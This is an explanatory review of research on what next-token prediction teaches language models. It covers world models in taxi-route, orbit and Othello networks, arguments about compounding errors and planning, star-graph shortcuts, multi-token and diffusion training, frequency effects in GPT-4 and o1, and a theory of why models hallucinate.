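This explains many of the failures, though a compression score of 0.69 is still well short of 1. It doesn't explain the failures of the networks trained on shortest routes. Only 12.7% of intersections met the same standard of decodability in the network trained on exact shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on noisy shortest routes. The noisy-route network had the same architecture and objective as the random-walk network, so the training routes must account for most of the difference between them. Its routes were less varied and fewer, totaling 1.7 billion tokens against 4.7 billion for the random walks.

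The training objective can also affect what a network learns about the world. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared one of these with a network of the same size that learned only to predict tokens. A probe recovered 94.8% of the tested street connections from the network trained on both tasks and 81.9% from the one trained only on tokens.

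### Planetary orbits

Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also applies to problems that don't involve planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, with the coordinates of the planets as tokens. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it briefly on a new task, which was to give the gravitational force on a planet:

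$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to predict forces. But after training on the correct forces at 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system, the network predicted the forces at the other points poorly. The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 other systems and used a program to search for formulas that fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

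Predicting the simulated orbits required little beyond Kepler's laws. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, and a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. But missing information about mass can't be the whole explanation, because Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again got a nonsensical formula.

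*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to the tokens. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Before training, the representations of two neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of intervals at opposite ends of the solar system. Even after training, the best linear fit from the network's token representations to true position explained only about 86% of the variation. This inaccuracy makes it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance.

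Liu and his co-authors therefore gave their networks ordinary numbers instead of tokens, and added noise during training to make long predictions more stable. A network given 100 earlier positions learned something like Kepler's account. Linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, and the force with about 0.9. For a network given only two positions, the probes recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so the network that learned the more fundamental physics did worse at the training task.

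The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. A network that sees only the last two positions therefore has to calculate something close to the force in order to predict well. The experiment also used the same strength of gravity for every orbit, and relied on probes without testing whether the networks used what the probes found. Even so, it suggests that the network in the 2025 study may have lacked Newton's model of the solar system while having something closer to Kepler's. A test for one world model cannot rule out every other.

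Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a model of the Othello board carries over to new tasks. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on 100 labelled openings. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer previously trained on Othello games scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. The Othello-trained transformer was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against the other's 0.84. It was especially likely to confuse boards that had the same legal next moves.

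This was a different network from Othello-GPT, so the two results may not apply to the same board representation. If they do, a network can use a board representation to choose moves without using it for an unrelated task. A network that confuses boards with the same legal moves may still have a board representation. The random-walk taxi network also gave similar representations to intersections with the same legal turns, and Beckmann and colleagues found that this grouping made many of its errors harmless.

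### Evidence from large language models

Such tests are harder to run on large language models, because nobody can list all the states of the world behind ordinary text. The 2024 taxi study therefore gave eight language models small logic puzzles about three people in three seats. The statements "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave only one arrangement, and so do "A is in seat 1" and "C is in seat 3". A model that tracks the arrangement should accept the same further statements in both cases. The study's compression score measures this. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored only 0.21 on compression, and the best score was 0.53. These models are now old, and the test examined only their answers. The later work on the taxi network showed that a system can fail such a test even when researchers can decode the correct state from its activity.

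Most of the evidence that language models learn models of the world comes from decoding their internal representations. According to Liu and colleagues, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a language model's representations of places can form a map of the world when projected onto a suitable plane. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar claim about spatial relations. But Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Michael Lepori and others that language models sometimes fail to use representations they have learned from a prompt. So a probe may recover a map that has little effect on what the model writes.

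*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the Othello test with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board. This extends the result beyond one small network. But the models still learned from Othello moves, so the study doesn't show what they would learn about the physical world from ordinary text.

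### Do these structures represent the world?

Philosophers can disagree about whether a network's map represents Manhattan, even if the map is accurate and the network uses it. Beckmann and colleagues apply two conditions for representation from the philosophical literature. Structural isomorphism requires the relations among the internal states to match the relations among the things they stand for. Exploitation requires the system to use this match to perform its task. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the random-walk network meets both conditions, because it encodes the intersections and the streets between them, and editing the taxi's position changes its turns accordingly.

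A sceptic could reply that the network's map would match any imaginary city with the same connections equally well, and that the network has no contact with streets, only with tokens such as "NW". On this view, it represents only the patterns in its training sequences. A defender could answer that the sequences have these patterns because of Manhattan's streets, which connects the map to Manhattan rather than an imaginary city. Whether this indirect connection is enough for the map to represent Manhattan depends on the theory of meaning, as it did for Bender and Koller's octopus.

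The experiments can still settle some narrower questions. The network seems to meet Millière and Buckner's condition that a system must be able to misrepresent something, because it sometimes encodes the wrong intersection and chooses a turn that would be legal there. Linear probes recovered the latitude and longitude of intersections very accurately, but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses these coordinates, as the exploitation condition requires. They have better evidence that the network represents which intersections connect than exactly where the intersections are.

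### A poor world model or none

Human world models are also patchy. A commuter may know the way to work but be unable to draw the streets on either side of it, and Kepler predicted orbits without a law of gravitation. If every inconsistency showed that a system had no world model, hardly anyone would have a model of their own city. This is a good reason not to demand a perfect score, but it doesn't show that the networks fail in the way people do. A commuter who meets a closed road can usually find another way, whereas the network trained on noisy shortest routes failed on more than a third of its routes when only 1% of turns were forced.

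The pattern of errors would be more informative than their number. Suppose a network treats a one-way street as two-way. If it has a coherent but inaccurate map, it should send taxis the wrong way down that street from many origins and on detours, and correcting that one connection inside the network should fix all these routes. If it has only learned habits tied to particular sequences, the error should appear on some routes but not on others that pass the same corner, and no single correction should fix them all.

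By this standard, the five formulas from the orbit network are evidence that it did not learn any single law of force, even a wrong one. The evidence on the random-walk taxi network is mixed. Its false streets did not form a consistent map, but strengthening its record of the taxi's position removed about two thirds of the routes with illegal turns. This suggests that the network has a usable map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position.

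## Whether a one-token objective rules out planning

Because a language model produces one token at a time and can't take any back, many people conclude that it can't plan. Some argue that small errors accumulate during generation until the text goes wrong. Others argue that a model trained only to predict the next token never learns to look further ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, complain that critics often confuse these two arguments, although a model could have either problem without the other.

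### Errors that accumulate

The best-known argument about generation comes from Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. A Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"), reproduces the posts in which he made it. "Autoregressive" means that the model produces each token from the ones before it. LeCun pictures the correct answers to a question as a tree, which branches wherever more than one continuation would be acceptable. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the tree, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1% and an answer of 500 tokens, this gives

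$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

or a 0.7% chance of a correct answer. Halving the error rate raises the chance only to about 8%. For a 90% chance, the model could make only one error in about 4,700 tokens, and longer answers would require an even lower rate. LeCun concluded that training can reduce the problem but never eliminate it. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, he repeated in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed".

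*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out that the algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. One is that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview. Suppose a model answers nine questions out of ten without any errors, but misunderstands the tenth and gets 10% of the tokens in that answer wrong. Its average error rate is 1%, yet 90% of its 500-token answers are perfect. We therefore can't use the average error rate alone to calculate how often long answers will be correct.

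One error can also make later errors more likely. Because a model never has to continue from its own mistakes during pretraining, it may not learn to recover from them. Irrelevant material can also build up in the context as a model works. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) argues mathematically that this buildup raises the error rate from one planning step to the next, while trimming the context to what is relevant keeps the rate fixed. Transformers working with trimmed contexts solved over 99% of new problems in two kinds of puzzle, block stacking and pancake sorting.

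LeCun's other assumption is that errors are permanent, since a token that leaves his tree leaves it for good. This is reasonable for an email that a model has already sent. But a model working on a maths problem can write that its last line was wrong and correct it. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going off track at each token, and a 10% chance of getting back on track at each token after that. In the long run, the probability that it is on track is

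$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.01} \approx 0.91$$

After 500 tokens, it would be on track 91% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on recovering from errors. For Miranda, the open question is whether errors in real systems, especially those with a program that checks the output, are as independent and permanent as the formula requires.

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model may have learned a good plan even if accumulated errors keep it from carrying that plan out. If each token is very likely to fit a good plan, another program could check the steps and go back whenever one fails. The formula would also apply to a person typing without a delete key, and few people would conclude that such a person can't plan.

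### Preparing for later tokens

For a transformer, next-token prediction rewards computation that helps with later tokens as well as the very next one, contrary to what the argument about training assumes. The model produces internal activity at every position in the text, and it can use that activity at later positions through attention. Adding a new token leaves the activity at earlier positions unchanged, so a plan that the model forms at one position stays available. A forum post, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, describes a language model as a function of the text so far and says that any strategies in it are "cleared at each step", but that function includes the activity at earlier positions.

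Training can also reward forming the plan, because the loss for a passage includes the losses at all its positions. If the activity at position $i$ affects the prediction at a later position $j$, gradient descent adjusts the computation at $i$ partly to lower the loss at $j$. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i}\,\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

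where $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position $i$. The terms with $j = i$ improve the immediate prediction. The terms with $j > i$ reward work that pays off later, even if it makes the immediate prediction slightly worse.

Training could teach a model to prepare for later tokens, but a model can also seem to prepare when it doesn't. For example, recognising that a text is in French helps to predict the next word, and happens to help with every word after that. Wu and colleagues call such by-products breadcrumbs. They call it pre-caching when a model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help with later ones. To measure pre-caching, they trained "myopic" transformers, in which later losses could not adjust the computation at earlier positions. These networks could still use earlier activity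 to predict later tokens, but training did not reward them for making that activity useful later.

The first experiment used an artificial task. At each position the network received a random number $x$, and the right answer was either $x$ or the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A small network has difficulty calculating ten sines at once, but it can calculate one at each position and add them up later. Transformers with ordinary training learned to do this even when only 1% of the answers required the sum, so that about 90% of the sines were never used in an answer. Their error score was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic transformers and 1.26 for always answering zero.

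Preparation mattered much less for ordinary text. A network the size of the smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic one kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The advantage of ordinary training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion weights. These models are small by current standards, and the passages had only 64 tokens, which limited how far ahead a model could prepare.

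*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a follow-up on Google's Gemma 2, also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. It describes linear maps that predict tokens several places ahead from the activity at one position. Features that seemed to come from pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that directly help with the next token. Being able to decode upcoming words from a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model plans. How far ahead a network encodes information also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks trained on artificial grammars mostly encoded information about the next few tokens, while networks trained to find paths also encoded a good deal about later ones.

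### Choosing a rhyme in advance

To show that a model plans, researchers need to find a word represented in its activity before the model writes it, and then change that plan. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in a study published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, beginning a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the end.

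The researchers' attribution graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where components for the sound of "it" activated components for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" components also helped produce the comparison in the middle of the line that begins with "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" components, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit".

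The researchers also inserted endings of their own. After a first line ending in "light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they activated the components for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They inserted "rabbit" and "green" in 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. Of the tokens they tried in the rabbit poem, this kind of change worked only at the line break.

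This is planning in the ordinary sense, since the model represents a later word and chooses earlier words that lead up to it. It shows that a system can output one token at a time and still look ahead. It is weaker evidence about next-token training, because Claude has also had post-training. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some planned words.

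However, pretraining does favor learning this. Poets often choose a rhyme first and write towards it, so the middle of a line contains hints of its ending. A model that predicts the ending early can better predict both the middle of the line and the rhyme.

### A shortcut through a star

Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for a task in which next-token training would fail to teach planning, and found a simple one. Each problem is a graph in which several arms extend from a central node. Suppose the arms are 12 → 7 → 31 → 5 and 12 → 44 → 9 → 20. The model receives the links in random order (31→5, 12→44, 7→31, 9→20, 12→7, 44→9), along with the start, 12, and the goal, 5. It then has to write the path 12, 7, 31, 5. The numbers are different in every graph, so the model has to learn a general method for finding the path.

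Working backwards makes this easy. The node before 5 is 31, the node before 31 is 7, and the node before 7 is 12. Working forwards, only the first step is difficult, because 12 leads to both 7 and 44. After that, each node has only one outgoing link.

During training, the model is given the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, a practice called teacher forcing. When it predicts 31, its input includes 12 and 7, so it only has to look up which node follows 7. It can predict 5 from 31 in the same way, so it can learn to predict every node after the first choice without working out which arm leads to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

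Once the model has learned this shortcut, only the choice between 7 and 44 still trains it to trace the path. Training doesn't reward partial progress on that choice, because a network that traces two links back correctly and then goes wrong is no more likely to name the right first node than one that guesses. If a path takes four steps and the network could use any of ten operations at each, only one combination in 10,000 works. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that the search would be much shorter for a network biased toward repeating the same operation at every step.

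They trained networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The results for GPT-2 Large, which had already had pretraining on text, were:

| Arms | Nodes per path, with centre | Ordinary training | Answer so far hidden | Answer written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
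| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the model did about as well as picking an arm at random, although it had learned the training examples perfectly on all but the 20-arm graphs. Given a randomly chosen first node, it followed that arm to the end at least 99.7% of the time on graphs with up to ten arms, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed in the same way. A small transformer given the correct first node made few mistakes afterwards, even on paths of 40 nodes, so compounding errors did not cause the failure.

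To remove the shortcut, the researchers replaced the earlier answer tokens with dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large then solved several kinds of graph. It learned the later nodes first, which suggests it worked backwards from the goal. But this training was too hard for the smaller networks, except on the simplest graph.

The most informative result comes from reversing the answers. The same network, still trained on next-token prediction, went from guessing to almost perfect when it wrote the path from the goal to the start, because it could then find each node with a single look-up. So the failure comes from combining the objective with a particular arrangement of the data, and next-token training doesn't rule out finding the path.

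Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but have not tested, that novels create the same problem. In their example, a hero's friend betrays him and later turns out to have been a double agent. A model can learn to predict this explanation from the earlier betrayal without ever learning to plan the explanation before writing the betrayal. The rhyming experiment gives some reason to doubt that the problem affects all text with hidden plans. Knowing only that a line must rhyme with "it" improves a model's predictions, whereas knowing only half of a path through a star graph does not.

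### Predicting several tokens at once

Another remedy is multi-token prediction, in which extra outputs predict tokens further ahead from the same position. With $k$ outputs, the loss is

$$L_k = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\ln P_m(x_{t+m} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $P_m$ is the probability from the output that predicts $m$ tokens ahead. With $k = 1$, this is ordinary next-token prediction. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested it on star graphs with two arms and five nodes per path. With 500,000 training examples, predicting just two tokens ahead raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. The trained network still generated one token at a time, using only its first output.

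Huang and colleagues explain this with three-node paths, such as 12 → 7 → 5. The first output has to predict 7, and the second has to predict 5, the goal. The second task is easy because the goal already appears in the prompt, and it trains the network's first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then look up the node that leads there. In ordinary training, the first layer gets no such separate signal. Huang and colleagues proved the result for a simplified two-layer transformer and found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer one on larger graphs.

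Multi-token prediction does more than remove the shortcut. In a tree that branches at every node, the previous node does not determine the next one. Ordinary training began to work on such trees with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. The advantage varied between tasks. In Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy only from 60% to 65%. In 3-SAT, where it has to make every clause of a logical formula true, accuracy rose from 10% to 87%.

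Huang and colleagues note that leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 already use a form of multi-token prediction, so "next-token prediction" does not quite describe even the pretraining of some models. But multi-token prediction does not solve every planning task. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that networks that predicted four tokens failed on star graphs with five arms and five nodes per path, while a network that also learned the order of upcoming tokens solved them perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that several multi-token methods made next-token predictions worse. Networks that predicted their own next internal state avoided this problem and solved all the star graphs in the study.

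Other remedies change the data or the way a model generates text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps ordinary training but inserts part of the later path into the training text as a subgoal. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), text-diffusion models, which don't have to generate from left to right, also solved the task, while the next-token model did no better than guessing.

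### How many steps training can discover

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) replicated the star-graph failure. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), a transformer can represent a solution, but it was still unknown whether ordinary training could find one. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found that ordinary training can do so if the arms are short enough. They trained each network on arms of a single length and asked only for the first node after the centre. A small transformer learned to do better than guessing when the arms had three nodes beyond the centre, but not four. The shortest arms in Bachmann and Nagarajan's main experiments also had four, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

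Larger models improved on this only slightly. After training on the task, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could handle five nodes beyond the centre. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, but it reached seven with examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. Newer models may do better, and seven is only a lower bound for GPT-5.4.

Models trained on five-node graphs could solve graphs with up to eight nodes, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing. The models could therefore carry out longer searches than they could discover from the final answer alone. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and others in which small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead because their training mixed easy graphs with hard ones. The easy graphs gave the networks a method they could extend, which suggests that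 the main obstacle was the lack of partial credit.

All these limits apply to planning a model does internally before it writes the next token. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search, the models solved graphs that required 20 steps, the most tested, after only 20 weight updates. Many current chatbots also write out intermediate steps, usually after further training that rewards correct answers. Each step becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so the model doesn't have to complete the search before producing its first token.

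## Strengths and failures that the objective helps to explain

The training objective doesn't determine which mechanism a network learns, but it may still help to predict what the network will do well and badly. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) defend this view in *Embers of Autoregression*, where they propose a "teleological approach" that predicts a system's behaviour from the problem that shaped it.

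Biologists often reason this way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. Someone could have predicted this from how the two birds feed, without studying their brains.

McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a language model has to solve in terms of the training task, the training text and the architecture. They leave out instruction tuning because it is a much smaller part of training. Their analysis is at Marr's computational level, so it does not cover the steps inside the network.

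The training objective helps to explain strengths as well as failures, because predicting varied text gives a model practice at many narrower tasks. For example, a model can learn to summarise by predicting what follows "In summary" (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*).

### Three predictions about probability

McCoy and colleagues made three predictions about models that are good at next-word prediction but not perfect:

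1. They do better at common tasks than at rare tasks of equal complexity, because training contains more examples of the common ones.
2. They do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer.
3. They sometimes do better when the input is probable, but this matters less than the probability of the answer.

The second prediction follows from Bayes' theorem:

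$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

In a simple cipher, only one sentence fits a given coded message. The first factor on the right should be zero for every other sentence, so the second factor should make no difference. But a trained network rarely rules out the alternatives completely. Suppose a coded word fits "owl" 20 times better than "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more likely in a sentence about building "a bridge of their own". The combined odds favour "own" by 50 to 1, so the network writes the wrong word. McCoy and colleagues expect the network to behave as if it calculated these two factors separately, but they don't claim that it does.

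### The tests on GPT-4

To test the predictions, the researchers chose tasks on which GPT-4 would make at least some mistakes. One used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People often hide spoilers on internet forums with a shift of 13, which turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!". The improbable answers were mostly scrambled sentences, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

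| Task | What differed | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating English into Pig Latin | Common or rare variant | 42% | 23% |
| Forming an acronym | First or second letters of the words | 76% | 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical or reverse order | 80% | 32% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

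These results are now historical, since GPT-4 dates from 2023. Still, task complexity doesn't easily explain the differences. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages encoded with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. The variants of Pig Latin differ only in the ending they add to words beginning with a vowel.

Sorting provided a useful control. In a large sample of web text, "alphabetical order" was about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order", while "ascending order" and "descending order" were about equally common. GPT-4 was much worse at sorting words in reverse alphabetical order, but it sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%).

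The mistakes also fit the second prediction. When an enciphered sentence contained an odd word, GPT-4 often replaced it with a likelier one, such as "others" instead of "otters". Its answers depended more on what people usually write when it understood the cipher less well. With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. It decoded one message about a doctor of humanities as the beginning of Hamlet's soliloquy.

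### The retest on a reasoning model

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with this model. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. It did far better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still depended heavily on the probability of the answer.

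For o1, the difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, its accuracy was 100% at forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% from second letters. Because scores this high could hide a difference, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with the letter *i*, o1 did substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse order. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did worse with 12 when the answer was less likely. It also wrote far more tokens before answering on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common ones, though its accuracy was nearly the same on both.

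*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o on ciphers with a shift of 12. In its best condition, the model got 36% of natural texts and 20% of random ones exactly right. But GPT-4o and o1 are both 2024 models, so these experiments don't show how large the effects are in 2026 models. Harder tasks may be needed to reveal them, as with o1.

### Why models make confident false statements

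Language models sometimes invent plausible facts, which people call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has one part about pretraining and another about how developers score models. The first part compares generating statements with judging them. Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Now imagine a test of whether a statement is valid, in which half the statements come from the same distribution as the training text and half are random errors. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above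 $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of the test that it gets wrong. The last term, $\delta$, compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts with their total probability in the training distribution.

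The inequality holds because both kinds of mistake on the test lead to false statements. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$ and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement too little probability, and the remainder goes to other statements. When errors greatly outnumber valid statements, most of that remainder goes to errors.

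Suppose that a certain kind of text states the birthdays of ten people equally often. There are ten valid statements and 3,640 errors, 364 for each person. A model has learned eight of the dates and has no information about the other two. It gives each of the eight true statements a probability of 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 730 possible statements about the other two people. Each of these gets 1/3,650, just below the threshold of 1/3,640. The model therefore rejects two true statements, which make up 10% of the test, and makes no other mistakes. Since $\delta$ is zero, its rate of false statements must be at least

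$$2 \times 0.1 - \frac{10}{3640} \approx 0.197$$

The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199. The model makes these errors even though its training data contains nothing false and its probabilities are reasonable.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model has failed to learn by using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations occurring only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already derived a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The bound applies to arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from patterns in the text.

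A model could avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know", or by answering only from a reliable database. But a base model that did this would no longer match its training text, and $\delta$ would be large. Training on cross-entropy loss tends to keep $\delta$ small, because whenever the two totals differ, the model can lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. So hallucination is a consequence of fitting the text well, and the result doesn't imply that every language model must hallucinate.

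Post-training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right is then worth 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance is worth none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that they examined scored answers simply as right or wrong. They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty to match. If the threshold is 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so the same guess is worth

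$$0.3 - 0.7 \times 9 = -6$$

points on average. This part of their account is an argument about incentives, and it assumes that developers train or select models to do well on such benchmarks. It is less certain than the mathematical result, but it does explain why false statements could persist after training that was partly meant to remove them.

### Objective, data or architecture

McCoy's results depend on the data at least as much as on the objective. The loss formula doesn't favour a shift of 3 over a shift of 2. If people had filled the web with messages encoded with a shift of 2, the same objective would probably have produced the opposite result. The loss does explain why a task's frequency matters, since a rare task contributes little to the average loss.

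Some failures have more to do with the architecture or input format than with the objective. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP", which makes its letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled the word out and found the single D. Tokens are a less likely explanation for GPT-4's trouble with ciphers, because it could spell 99.9% of the words in a separate test.

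Kalai's explanation of false statements applies to any model that fits a probability distribution to text, whether or not it predicts words from left to right. Researchers can test more directly what the order of prediction contributes by changing it and seeing which abilities and failures remain.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. Their model, LLaDA, has 8 billion weights and learned from 2.3 trillion tokens. For each passage, the training program chose a share $r$ between 0 and 1 at random, hid each token with that probability, and trained the network to restore the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The loss is

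$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\,\text{hidden}} \ln P(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over passages, values of $r$ and choices of hidden tokens. Dividing by $r$ prevents passages with few hidden tokens from counting for less. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with a row of hidden tokens and predicts them all at once. It keeps the predictions in which it has most confidence, hides the others again and repeats the process.

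LLaDA, a diffusion model, could still learn in context. With five examples in the prompt, it scored 65.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.4% for Meta's LLaMA3 8B, which predicts the next token. With three examples on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, LLaDA scored 49.8% and LLaMA3 scored 57.6%. The two models learned from different data, and LLaMA3 had much more of it. In a better-controlled comparison, Nie and colleagues trained diffusion and next-token models with about 1 billion weights each, using the same architecture and data. They then compared larger models of both kinds trained on shared data. Across six tests, the diffusion models did about as well overall as the next-token models for the same amount of computation.

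Results from a successor, iLLaDA, suggest that this holds with more training. Nie, Min and colleagues (*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2026) trained it on 12 trillion tokens. Its base model averaged 63.9% on eight benchmarks, against 63.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model trained on 18 trillion. More than half of this small lead came from a scoring method for multiple-choice answers that the researchers adopted because it improved iLLaDA's results. After instruction tuning, iLLaDA fell behind, with 67.1% against 77.1% on a different set of seven benchmarks. The researchers attribute most of that gap to Qwen's additional reinforcement learning and acknowledge that the comparison is not fully matched.

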